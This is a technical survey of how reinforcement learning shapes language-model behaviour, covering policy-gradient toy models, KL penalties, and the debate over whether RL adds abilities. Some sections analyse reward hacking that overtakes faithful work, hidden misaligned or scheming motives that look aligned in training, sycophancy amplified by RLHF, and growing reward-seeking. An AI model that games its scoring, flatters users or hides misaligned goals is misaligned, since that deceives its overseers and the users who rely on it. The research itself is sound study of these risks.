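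With longer answers, the equation has extra terms that depend on the model's probabilities, which change during training, and Im and Li have no comparable guarantee. When all layers train, the hidden states change too. Razin and colleagues analyze only instantaneous changes in the log-probabilities and leave how these evolve over a whole run to future work. Chen and colleagues use their equations to diagnose training, not to predict its exact path.

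Later steps of training can move an answer's probability in the opposite direction from the first step. *ACPO* (2026) reports that when models that process images and text were trained with DPO, the preferred answers' average reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, rose early and then declined to about $+2$, while that of the rejected answers fell to about $-25$. The preferred answers' average log-probability therefore remained higher than under the reference model. To predict such a reversal, a theory would need an equation for how the gradients $s_+$ and $s_-$ change during training.

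## Which of a model's existing behaviours does reinforcement learning amplify?

Unlike DPO on a fixed set of pairs, reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, so it can't reward an answer the model never writes and has many chances to reward a common one. The outcome therefore depends on the model's behaviour before training as well as on the reward. The simplest solvable model of this process treats the policy as a choice among a few whole behaviours, each with its own adjustable logit.

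### Three behaviours and their logits

Let behaviour $i$ have logit $\theta_i$, probability $\pi_i = e^{\theta_i}/Z$ with $Z=\sum_j e^{\theta_j}$, and reward $r_i$. Training raises the average reward $\bar r=\sum_j\pi_jr_j$. Raising $\theta_i$ changes $\pi_i$ at the rate $\pi_i(1-\pi_i)$ and every other $\pi_j$ at the rate $-\pi_i\pi_j$. Adding up the effects on $\bar r$ gives the policy gradient,

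$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt}=\frac{\partial\bar r}{\partial\theta_i}=\pi_i\,(r_i-\bar r).$$

Each behaviour's logit changes at a rate equal to the behaviour's probability times its reward minus the average reward. Suppose behaviours $a$ and $b$ earn 1 and $c$ earns 0, with probabilities 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. The average reward is 0.3, so the logits change at rates 0.14, 0.07 and $-0.21$. The logit of $a$ grows twice as fast as that of $b$, although both earn the same reward, because the model produces $a$ twice as often.

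The lead keeps growing. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d}{dt}e^{-\theta_i}=-e^{-\theta_i}\,\pi_i\,(r_i-\bar r)=-\frac{r_i-\bar r}{Z},$$

which is the same for $a$ and $b$. The difference $e^{-\theta_b}-e^{-\theta_a}$ is therefore constant. If each logit starts as the logarithm of its probability, the difference is $10-5=5$, and the ratio of the two probabilities is

$$\frac{\pi_a}{\pi_b}=\frac{e^{-\theta_b}}{e^{-\theta_a}}=1+5\,e^{\theta_a}.$$

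This ratio grows for as long as $\theta_a$ does. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) derives the conserved difference and proves that every behaviour with less than the highest reward dies out. The paper leaves open whether the leader among the best behaviours takes over completely. The leader does take over, because the three speeds always add up to zero, which keeps the sum of the logits constant. If $\theta_a$ stopped at some finite value, $\theta_b$ would stay below it, so $\theta_c$ could not fall without limit and $c$ would keep some probability. Since $c$ dies out, both $\theta_a$ and the ratio must grow without limit.

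| Training time | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| 10 | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| 62 | 92.5% | 6.5% | 1% |

The takeover slows near the end because the gradient shrinks as failures disappear. Most of the practically important change in the ratio happens while the success rate is still rising.

### Luck, and a hack that pays better

In July 2026, Edward James Young and others at Geodesic published three toy models built on this policy in a post on the forum LessWrong. Geodesic, a non-profit AI safety organization in Cambridge, England, studies which starting point for reinforcement learning most reliably leads to an aligned model, so it is mainly concerned with the effect of the initial probabilities.

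Their first model replaces the exact gradient with an estimate from samples, as real training does. It samples a group of answers, then changes each behaviour's logit by that behaviour's share of the group times the difference between its reward and the group's average reward. Suppose the two good behaviours, $a$ and $b$, each have a probability of 10 per cent and $c$ has 80, and a group of four contains one $a$ and three $c$'s. The logits change by 0.1875 for $a$, 0 for $b$ and $-0.1875$ for $c$. At a learning rate of 1, $a$ rises to 13.6 per cent and $b$ only to 11.3, so the next group is more likely to contain $a$ than $b$. In Geodesic's simulations, runs from the same symmetrical start ended with very different mixtures of $a$ and $b$. Larger groups and smaller steps reduced the differences between runs, since they bring each update closer to the exact gradient.

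In the second model, a faithful attempt at a task succeeds 80 per cent of the time and earns 0.8 on average, while a hack that games the scoring always earns 1. If the policy is faithful 10 per cent of the time, hacks 1 per cent of the time and otherwise fails, the faithful logit initially rises at a rate of 0.071 and the hacking logit at 0.009, so the policy learns the faithful behaviour first.

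But the hack still eventually dominates. Once failures are gone, the average reward is only slightly above 0.8, the hack's logit still rises and the faithful one falls. The hack takes about 270 units of time to grow from a 1 per cent share to half, and about 2,530 from 0.1 per cent. Making a hack ten times rarer before training therefore delays it roughly tenfold, which may be enough if training stops in time. The delay is less dependable with sampled updates, because a few early hacks can start the feedback. Geodesic found that some starting points that stayed safe under the exact gradient for the simulated length of training sometimes led to hacking with sampled updates.

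*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) shows how long a policy's starting probabilities can delay learning. In an example with three actions, the best action started at 5 per cent, a worse one at 1 per cent and the third at 94 per cent, and training came close to the best policy within 100 steps. When the best action started at 1 per cent and the worse one at 5 per cent, training first moved towards the worse action and took more than 7,000 steps to get away from it.

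All these results depend on the factor $\pi_i$ in the gradient, which arises because softmax turns logits into probabilities. Barzdukas and colleagues point out that the natural gradient, which measures a step by how far it changes the probabilities instead of the logits, removes this factor. Each logit then changes at rate $r_i$, and two behaviours with equal rewards keep their original ratio. The hack would need only 23 units of time if it started at 1 per cent and 35 if it started at 0.1 per cent. Language-model training uses neither method exactly, and Geodesic lists other parameterizations among the open questions.

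### Motives that look alike in training

Geodesic's third model puts the softmax over motives instead of behaviours. Each motive has its own probabilities of completing or failing a task, and the policy is a weighted mixture of the motives. If motive $k$ has weight $w_k$ and its actions have average reward $r_k$, the policy's average reward is $\sum_kw_kr_k$, so the weights follow the same equation as before.

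Suppose a policy mixes three motives. An ineffective motive completes 10 per cent of tasks both in training and out of distribution, an aligned one completes 90 per cent in both, and a misaligned one completes 90 per cent in training but only 10 per cent out of distribution. The ineffective motive starts with 70 per cent of the weight, the aligned one with 20 and the misaligned one with 10. By the time training has reduced the ineffective motive's weight to 10 per cent, the aligned one has 75 and the misaligned one 15. The policy then completes 82 per cent of training tasks and 70 per cent of tasks out of distribution. If the aligned and misaligned motives swap starting weights, the training curve is identical, but at the same point the policy completes only 22 per cent of tasks out of distribution.

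No measurement of training performance could distinguish these two runs. But the result holds only if the two motives earn exactly the same reward. Geodesic suggests that a model with a scheming motive may sometimes defect during training, which would reveal the motive. The scheming motive would then earn slightly less reward than an honest motive, which could overtake it from a much smaller initial weight.

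### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas and colleagues built language models that the mixture describes well. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B Instruct on invented transcripts of two characters, Alice and Bob, answering school science questions. Each question was labelled "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Alice answered correctly under label A and refused under label B, while Bob did the reverse, and each answer began with the character's name. After fine-tuning, the model answered as each character about half the time.

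The model was then trained by reinforcement learning only on questions labelled A, with rewards for correct answers but not for either name. Over five runs, the probability of Alice rose to nearly 1. Accuracy on the same questions rose from 40 to 63 per cent under label A and fell from 40 per cent to zero under label B. Training on label B instead favoured Bob and ruined performance under label A. The trained model still had the knowledge, since its accuracy under label A nearly matched the original Gemma's 65 per cent.

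Accuracy should double when the probability of Alice doubles, but it didn't. Barzdukas and colleagues attribute this to their evaluation, which always took the model's most likely token and so magnified small imbalances in the starting mixture. In a preliminary run with ordinary sampling, accuracy doubled from 30 to 60 per cent.

The pattern also held in three other models of up to 27 billion parameters, and when two real question sets replaced the labels. It held again with twenty characters, each answering under three of six labels. Training on labels A, D and F selected the one character that answered under all three, and accuracy under the other labels fell to zero.

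These experiments test whether training suppresses lower-rewarded characters. An experiment with years as labels gives more evidence about characters with equal rewards. Its three characters answered questions dated up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones, and they supplied 80, 15 and 5 per cent of the fine-tuning transcripts. Training on questions from 2025 rewards the last two characters equally. Afterwards the 2025 character had 81 per cent of the probability and the 2026 character had at most 19 per cent, so the ratio between them was at least 4.3, up from 3 in the transcripts. If the fine-tuned model reproduced the ratio in its data, this result fits the softmax gradient better than the natural gradient, which would have kept the ratio at 3. A further round of training on questions from 2026 raised the 2026 character to 96 per cent. Accuracy on questions from 2027 was zero throughout,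 because none of the characters answered them.

Barzdukas and colleagues call their construction artificial and found it hard to combine its more realistic variants. They offer it as proof that such failures can happen, but don't claim that the failures arise naturally. Geodesic similarly cautions that its toy models, which have three behaviours and one task, don't prove that language models behave this way.

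Reinforcement learning may also amplify more than one behaviour in a real model. In the softmax model the mixture is the same for every prompt, whereas a network could learn to answer as Alice under label A and as Bob under label B. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports something like this in controlled experiments on reasoning, where reinforcement learning led models to use different strategies from pretraining for different types of problem. Barzdukas's model was never trained on both labels, so nothing in its training encouraged it to learn this.

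When a model trains on several tasks, a behaviour that earns reward on all of them may have an advantage over habits that earn reward on only one. *Physics of RL*, a post about another toy model, examines when training selects reward-seeking, meaning reasoning about what will score well. In that model, more varied training tasks let reward-seeking dominate from a lower starting probability, and the threshold plotted against task variety is nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales. Some related evidence comes from a real training run. OpenAI took successive versions of a model from reinforcement learning on capabilities and used synthetic documents to teach them that the grader's preferences differed from those of some other authority. Later versions sided with the grader more strongly, while their preferences between other authorities changed little. This shows that sensitivity to the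 grader grew, but it doesn't show that the feedback in the toy models caused the growth.

### When every answer earns the same

A behaviour's logit moves only if its reward differs from the average. If all the answers that a model is likely to give earn about the same, learning nearly stops, however poor those answers are. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove this for language models in general. For a prompt $x$ with average reward $V(x)$,

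$$\|\nabla V(x)\|\le 6\,L\,\gamma\,s^{2/3},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's answers, $L$ the length of an answer in tokens and $\gamma$ a bound on how strongly the logits respond to the weights.

The effect on training time is easy to calculate when there are only two answers, one right and one wrong. The table compares gradient flow on the reward with supervised fine-tuning on the right answer.

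| Initial probability of the right answer | Time to reach 50%, reinforcement learning | Time to reach 50%, SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 54 | 2.8 |
| 0.1% | 506 | 4.0 |

Reinforcement learning pushes a model toward the right answer in proportion to that answer's current probability, whereas SFT pushes hardest when the probability is low. Razin and colleagues prove a similar difference for linear models with orthogonal inputs, where training time grows at least as $1/s^2$ for reinforcement learning and at most as $\log(1/s)$ for SFT.

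Razin and colleagues looked for the effect in seven text-generation datasets, using the small language models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three datasets had many prompts with low rewards that hardly varied. In one of these, NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward variation and the change in its reward was 0.48 for reinforcement learning and 0.05 for SFT. Poor exploration could also have caused this, since a model that never samples a good answer can't learn from it. But learning also stalled in small classification tasks where they computed the exact gradient over all possible answers instead of sampling them.

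Higher learning rates did not help on NarrativeQA, because they enlarge the steps for every prompt and leave the stalled prompts as far behind as before. A short stage of SFT before reinforcement learning did help, raising the final training reward from 0.10 to 0.54. With only 1 per cent of the labelled prompts and 40 per cent of the steps, SFT still led to 96 per cent of the reward reached after a full SFT stage. An SFT stage is not always necessary, though. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues found in *RL Excursions during Pre-training* that reinforcement learning worked on base models from very early in pre-training and often matched SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

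The problem is more severe in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. *Why2Speak* (2026) notes that a group whose answers all earn the same reward produces no update. If a model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, a group of eight attempts contains a success only about 8 per cent of the time. GRPO usually also divides each reward's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This enlarges the updates from the few groups with differing rewards but can't produce one from a group with identical rewards.

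Training therefore learns mostly from prompts on which the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that when a base model's few successes are concentrated on a few problems, ordinary reinforcement learning collapses towards those successes.

### Why confidence rises and diversity falls

In the three-behaviour example, the policy first becomes more varied, as probability moves from the common failure to the two successes, and then less varied, as $a$ becomes dominant. Its entropy, a measure of spread, rises from 0.80 to 0.89 after one step of size 1, then falls to 0.30 by the time failures have dropped to 1 per cent. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) show in *Entropy-preserving reinforcement learning* that many policy-gradient algorithms naturally reduce entropy during training.

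The softmax model gives each behaviour a separate logit, so reinforcing one affects the others only through the requirement that probabilities sum to 1. In a language model, different answers share weights. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, extends Ren and Sutherland's analysis of a single training step to reinforcement learning and splits the NTK into two parts:

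$$K = (h\cdot h')\,I + W\,J\,J'^{\top}W^\top.$$

Here $h$ and $h'$ are the hidden states at two positions, $W$ is the output layer, and $J$ and $J'$ are the derivatives of the hidden states with respect to the other weights. The first part comes from changes to the output layer and the second from changes to the features.

When the model samples token $y$ and earns a positive reward, the first part moves the logits at every other position in proportion to $h\cdot h'$, the inner product of the hidden states at the two positions. The sampled token's logit rises by $1-\pi_y$ times this factor, and every other token's falls. If all the inner products are positive, rewarding a token raises its logit relative to every other token's in all contexts, even those where it doesn't fit. Tomihari measured the cosine between hidden states from different samples and found averages of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B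 and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, with no negative values. Since the sampled tokens tend to be ones to which the model already gives high probability, Tomihari concludes that training sharpens the model's existing preferences.

The last step has a gap, because positive rewards alone don't make the average update favour likely tokens. Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 and both earn a reward of 1. Sampling the first moves its logit by $+0.3$, and sampling the second moves the first one's logit by $-0.7$, so the average change is $0.7\times0.3-0.3\times0.7=0$. The changes also cancel for whole answers that earn equal rewards. Confidence rises on average if the likely answers also earn more, and it can rise in a single run because the updates from random samples don't cancel exactly.

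The experiments do show the rise in confidence. Tomihari trained Pythia-2.8B with GRPO, using a reward model to score its answers. The entropy of the first token fell steadily, and the answers became more alike in meaning and style. Entropy was 1.5 after one pass over high-reward data and 2.4 after one pass over low-reward data. This suggests that confidence grew mainly where answers already earned high rewards, which would supply the missing step. However, the two datasets also contained different prompts.

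*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about diversity. It proves that reinforcement learning produces a balanced distribution across answers in a solvable, shallow model trained for a single step. One answer's early lead cannot compound in a single step, but real training takes hundreds or thousands of steps.

### What a penalty for leaving the base policy changes

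With RLHF's KL penalty, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, as in the derivation of DPO. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes this as preserving the base policy while tilting it by the reward. Behaviours with equal rewards have the same factor $e^{r/\beta}$, so $a$ and $b$ return to their original ratio of 2 to 1 if training runs long enough. With $\beta=0.1$, they end at about 67 and 33 per cent.

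The penalty also makes the effect of the hack's initial rarity permanent. The hack's advantage of 0.2 multiplies its odds against the faithful behaviour by $e^{0.2/\beta}$. If the base model is ten times as likely to be faithful as to hack, the odds of hacking become 0.74 to 1 with $\beta=0.1$, so faithful attempts remain more common. With $\beta=0.05$, the odds of hacking become 5.5 to 1.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that whether a class of many answers becomes more common depends on its average of $e^{r/\beta}$ rather than its average reward $r$, which gives rare, very high rewards extra weight. Suppose honest corrections always receive a reward of 0.5, while flattering answers receive 0.3 nine times out of ten and 1 otherwise. Flattery gets a lower average reward, 0.37, and with $\beta=1$ it becomes less common relative to corrections. With $\beta=0.1$, its odds relative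 to corrections rise fifteenfold.

The form of the penalty also matters. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes a penalty that compares only the total probabilities of good and bad answers with the reference, and finds that it doesn't affect how probability is divided within each group. Reversing the KL divergence, so that it weights each strategy by its reference probability, penalizes dropping a strategy more heavily. But *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that this doesn't prevent collapse when one strategy has a higher reward than the rest. If the best strategy has reference probability $\nu$ and its reward is at least $\Delta$ higher than any other's, the other strategies together keep at most $\beta(1-\nu)/\Delta$ of the probability. If the best strategy is a hack with $\nu=0.1$, $\Delta=0.2$ and $\beta=0.01$, the others keep at most 4.5 per cent.

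A strong penalty can preserve diversity but limit learning. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compared it with replay, which trains the model again on different correct solutions found during training, using a model with half a billion parameters. On a task called PantryPlan, where the initial policy was already diverse, a penalty of $\beta=0.3$ gave a diversity score of 0.93, against 0.56 for replay, and the model solved slightly more problems within eight attempts. On another task, MathIR, the same penalty also gave more diversity, but the model solved only 21 per cent of problems, against 82 per cent with replay. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes changing the objective instead, by dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability. The probability of each outcome then becomes proportional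 to its reward, so a hack with a reward of 1 and a faithful attempt with a reward of 0.8 would end at 56 and 44 per cent.

None of these penalties distinguishes between motives that produce the same answers. In Geodesic's third model, a KL penalty computed on training answers depends only on how often the policy completes the task, so it affects the aligned and misaligned motives equally. The difference between them is still conserved, and the initially more common motive still increases its lead. Training now stops where reward and penalty balance, but nothing restores the original ratio. If 10 per cent of the weight is then on the ineffective motive, a lead of 2 to 1 has grown to 5 to 1.

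## Can reinforcement learning teach what the pretrained model almost never does?

A behaviour that the base model rarely shows is rarely rewarded, so reinforcement learning strengthens it slowly at first. Researchers disagree about how much this limits real language models. Some think reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the base model already has, while others think it can add new ones.

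### Counting successes over many attempts

Both sides usually measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 also counts problems that the model solves only rarely.

Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10 per cent of the time and another 1 per cent, and training raises the first rate to 90 per cent but lowers the second to zero. Averaged over the two problems, pass@1 rises from 5.5 to 45 per cent, while pass@256 falls from 96 to 50 per cent.

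*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher at small $k$, but the base models overtook them as $k$ grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at $k=128$. In one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell steadily. On a set of competition problems, the base model could also solve nearly everything the trained model could.

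Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to grade-school problems that the base model rarely solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one of the model's correct answers came with sound reasoning. They also found that distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, raised pass@k at every $k$, so pass@k can detect new abilities.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar crossing for a 14-billion-parameter model and concludes flatly that reinforcement learning does not expand what a model can do. Its evidence is thin. Pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, which could be the difference between solving 20 and 19 problems out of 30.

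In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) replaced training with random search. They made 5,000 copies of a pretrained model, added random noise to the weights of each, kept the 50 that scored best on training problems and combined their answers by voting. This mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning at equal training compute. Selecting the 50 copies adds at most about 400 bits of information, so nearly all of the ability must have come from pretraining. However, voting gave the method an advantage over baselines that answered only once, and Gan and Isola attribute part of the gain to better formatting.

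### Is the change just sharpening?

If reinforcement learning only made a model's most likely answers even more likely, developers could get the same result without training. Power sampling is an attempt to do this. It raises the base model's probability for each whole answer to a power, then rescales. A power of 4 changes the probabilities of two answers from 60 and 40 per cent to 84 and 16 per cent.

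Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried this on Qwen3-4B-Base. On MATH-500, a set of fairly easy competition problems, power sampling raised accuracy from 71.1 to 73.5 per cent, while reinforcement learning reached 84.4. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, power sampling scored 9.6 per cent, no better than the 10.0 from ordinary sampling and well below the 23.1 from reinforcement learning. The sampler is only approximate, and it nearly doubled the share of AIME responses that never reached a final answer, so the failure may be partly due to the sampler.

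Zhang and colleagues then let the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. This changed only about 4 per cent of tokens and recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain on 120 AIME problems. Forcing the base model to begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35 per cent of the gain.

These results favour the first side, since the base model could produce most of a response itself once something steered it. But the steering still involved about 250 choices per response, or 4 per cent of an average of 6,200 tokens. When Zhang and colleagues used the base model's most probable token at such positions, accuracy was 14.7 per cent, compared with 18.4 per cent with the trained model's tokens, so reinforcement learning had taught the model something about which choices to make. It had also removed some useful variety, since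 the mixture solved 67.5 per cent of the problems within 256 attempts and the trained model solved only 61.4 per cent.

### Chess moves before and after training

In chess, researchers can list every option at each step and check which is right, which they can't do with ordinary language models. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games and fine-tuned them on synthetic reasoning written as chess moves. They then trained the models on puzzles with reinforcement learning, rewarding a model only if it found every move of the solution. They measured a model's probability for each legal move by averaging over 128 sampled chains of reasoning.

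On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the fine-tuned model already favoured. On hard ones, it often raised a correct move with a probability below 5 per cent into the top three. It also often strengthened a wrong move that the model already favoured, while the correct move stayed outside the top three. In the larger models, pass@1 kept rising but pass@16 hardly changed.

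Shen and colleagues also tested whether raising the old policy's probabilities to a single power could produce the new policy. For a 50-million-parameter model after 750 steps, the best power, 1.35, accounted for only 17 per cent of the difference between the two policies, so reinforcement learning did more than sharpen the old policy equally at every position.

This is good evidence against pure sharpening but weaker evidence for new abilities, because the fine-tuned model had already played these moves, though rarely. A move with a probability of 4 per cent turns up in 28 per cent of groups of eight attempts, often enough for training to find and reinforce it.

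The experiments with language models used open models of at most 32 billion parameters and trained them fairly briefly. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more reinforcement learning could give a model abilities that its base model lacks. Solvable models can at least show how the amount of training needed depends on how rare the correct behaviour is.

### The base model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study a model that writes an answer of $N$ tokens, each chosen from $k$ options. It picks each token with probability

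$$p_w(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\;\propto\; e^{\,w\cdot\phi(x,\,y_{<i},\,y_i)},$$

where the features $\phi$ are frozen and only the weights $w$ train. Every prompt has exactly one correct answer. Some weight vector of length 1 scores each correct token at least $\gamma$ higher than any alternative, provided the tokens before it are correct.

The reward is 1 if the entire answer is right and 0 otherwise. A correct answer triggers a gradient step that makes it more likely, and a wrong one leaves the weights unchanged, so training amounts to supervised learning on the correct answers that are sampled. The attempts come from an equal mix of the base model and random guesses, while the trained weights start at zero.

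If the base model gives the correct answer a probability of $\alpha$, finding it takes about $1/\alpha$ attempts. In the most economical version, the current model tries first, and the search with the base model begins only if it fails. The model makes only about $1/\gamma^2$ mistakes in all, so reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes about

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac1\alpha+\frac1\varepsilon\right)$$

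checks of an answer, up to logarithmic factors. With $\alpha=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, that is 120 in units of $1/\gamma^2$. A simpler version with one attempt per prompt needs $1/(\alpha\varepsilon\gamma^2)$, or 2,000 in the same units.

Real prompts differ in difficulty. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$ over a whole distribution of prompts, training can ignore the hardest fraction $\varepsilon$, so the amount of training needed depends on the lowest success rate among the rest, which takes the place of $\alpha$. This rate is the $\varepsilon$-quantile of the base model's probability of answering correctly, which Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call the likelihood quantile.

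Suppose the base model succeeds half the time on 80 per cent of prompts, 1 per cent of the time on another 15 per cent, and no more often than random guessing on the last 5 per cent.

| Target error | Likelihood quantile | Checks, in units of $1/\gamma^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.5 | 6 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 110 |
| 4% | $k^{-N}$ | about $k^N$ |

With 32 possible tokens and answers of 128 tokens, $k^N$ is about $10^{192}$. This jump is the base model barrier. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that no algorithm with the same access to the base model and the reward can do much better in the worst case. They also prove that improving supervised pretraining without adding labelled examples can't generally avoid the barrier.

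All prompts share the weights $w$, so training on solvable prompts could improve the answers to the others if their features overlap. The lower bound is a worst-case result, using problems built so that such help is not enough. In the paper's simulation, the prompts form 32 clusters pointing in nearly perpendicular directions, which also limits how much one cluster can help another. Four clusters started with a success probability below $10^{-12}$, and training with whole-answer rewards never improved them.

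Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also compared Qwen3-8B with its base model on MATH-500. Both had an estimated success rate of zero on the hardest problems, but the estimates used only 64 answers per problem. A model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time fails all 64 attempts more than half the time, so the comparison can't distinguish problems a model never solves from those it rarely solves.

### Do rewards for each step remove the barrier?

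With a process reward, a checker reports after every token whether the answer is correct so far. If an answer has three tokens and the base model gets each right 10 per cent of the time, the model needs about 1,000 attempts to get the whole answer right. With a checker, the model can retry each token separately, so it needs only about 30 single-token attempts.

Process rewards generally reduce the search from at most $k^N$ attempts to about $Nk$, or 4,096 in the simulation's setting. The base model then only has to give each correct token a reasonable probability when the previous tokens are right. In the simulation, process rewards improved the four clusters that whole-answer rewards had left at zero.

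Process rewards remove the barrier in this model, but they rely on the strong assumption that the checker recognizes every prefix of the only correct answer. Anyone who can query the checker for all $k$ options at each position can read off the full answer and use it for supervised learning. Nobody has such a checker for an unsolved research problem, and judging a half-finished solution may be as hard as finishing it. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu leave open how to learn an accurate process reward.

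### When worked solutions are rare but present

A base model may hardly ever write good solutions even if its pretraining data included them. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues analyze this case with the parity task in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025). The input is a list of $d$ bits, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the answer is their product.

The product is extremely hard for neural networks to learn in one step, because flipping any single bit changes the answer. It is easy to learn when the training data include the running products $x_1,\ x_1x_2,\ x_1x_2x_3$ and so on. In this theory, a fraction $p$ of the training sequences include these steps, and the rest give only the final answer.

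After next-token training, the model writes the long form with probability $p$ and then answers correctly. Otherwise it writes a one-token guess, which is right half the time. Sampling from the model therefore gives an accuracy of $(1+p)/2$. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, is less accurate than sampling when $p$ is below one third.

To see why, consider the first two tokens. Every long solution begins with $x_1$, and so does half of the short guesses, so the first token is $x_1$ with probability $(1+p)/2$. Greedy decoding therefore writes $x_1$. After that, the probabilities are

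$$P(\text{continue})=\frac{2p}{1+p},\qquad P(\text{stop})=\frac{1-p}{1+p}.$$

If $p<\tfrac13$, stopping is more likely than continuing, and the model outputs the first bit as its answer, which is no more accurate than chance. At $p=0.25$, it stops with probability 0.6, even though it could solve the task perfectly by continuing.

The reinforcement learning stage samples answers, keeps those in which everything written is correct, and trains the model to reproduce them. All of the long solutions survive but only half of the short guesses, so the new share of long solutions is

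$$p'=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)/2}=\frac{2p}{1+p},\qquad \frac{p'}{1-p'}=2\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The odds of a long solution double every round. Greedy decoding succeeds once they exceed 1 to 2, so the number of rounds needed is $\log_2\frac{1-p}{2p}$, rounded up.

| Initial share of worked solutions | Initial accuracy when sampling | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 62.5% | 1 |
| 10% | 55% | 3 |
| 1% | 50.5% | 6 |
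| 0.1% | 50.05% | 9 |

The factor of two comes from the two possible answers. If blind guesses were right only one time in ten, the odds would grow tenfold per round.

Tsilivis and colleagues prove these results for a chain of linear predictors whose fixed features include products of two bits. Transformers behaved similarly. With 50 bits and $p=0.25$, greedy accuracy stayed at chance after more than 10 million pretraining sequences, then quickly reached 100 per cent under reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning helped only if pretraining had run long enough for the model to learn the long form. In a test on seven-digit multiplication, with worked solutions making up 10 per cent of the data, the model never learned the long form during pretraining, and reinforcement learning failed too.

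The dispute depends heavily on the measure, as multiplication of shorter numbers shows. Some models' greedy accuracy rose from near zero to near 100 per cent after reinforcement learning, so by that measure they gained a new ability. But a model that writes a correct long solution 10 per cent of the time before training has a pass@64 of 99.9 per cent, so by that second measure it already had the ability.

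Tsilivis and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on grade-school mathematics data containing only 5 per cent worked solutions. Reinforcement learning quickly raised its accuracy to that of a model trained on worked solutions alone, and then higher. The later answers no longer resembled the fine-tuning data. Tsilivis and colleagues suspect that the model was by then drawing on its original pretraining, which their theory doesn't cover.

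### Regression in place of reinforcement learning

Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2026) ask in *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* which data suit each kind of post-training. They state that their theory replaces the usual reinforcement learning with regression on final answers, which they call outcome supervision. It involves no sampling, advantage estimates or policy gradients.

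The model has one linear attention layer. It reads examples $(x_i,\ w^\ast\!\cdot x_i)$ and must output the hidden vector $w^\ast$, improving its guess over several steps. If $S$ is the covariance of the inputs in the prompt and $V$ the trained matrix, each step multiplies the remaining error by $I+VS$. The outcome loss after $k$ steps is therefore

$$\tfrac12\big\|(I+VS)^k\,w^\ast\big\|^2.$$

For long prompts, pretraining on inputs with covariance $\Sigma_0$ gives $V\approx-\Sigma_0^{-1}$. Each step then multiplies the error along a given direction by $1-s/s_0$, where $s_0$ is the variance along that direction in pretraining and $s$ is the variance in the new task.

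If $s_0=1$ and $s=1.5$, the factor is $-0.5$, and three steps reduce the error to an eighth of its size. If pretraining hardly covered the direction, with $s_0=0.1$ and $s=1.1$, the factor is $-10$, and three steps make the error a thousand times larger. For a target of size 1, the gradient of the outcome loss is about 0.14 in the first direction and 330,000 in the second. With a learning rate small enough for the second direction, training makes almost no progress in the first. Javanmard and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision needs a lot of data and many steps, and that it works best on tasks the base model has partly learned.

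In this theory, SFT supplies a target for every step, so the loss contains no high powers. If each target covers half of the remaining distance, the gradient in the badly covered direction is about 15 instead of 330,000. SFT can therefore learn from examples that are very hard for the base model. These examples are also the most useful because they cover what pretraining missed.

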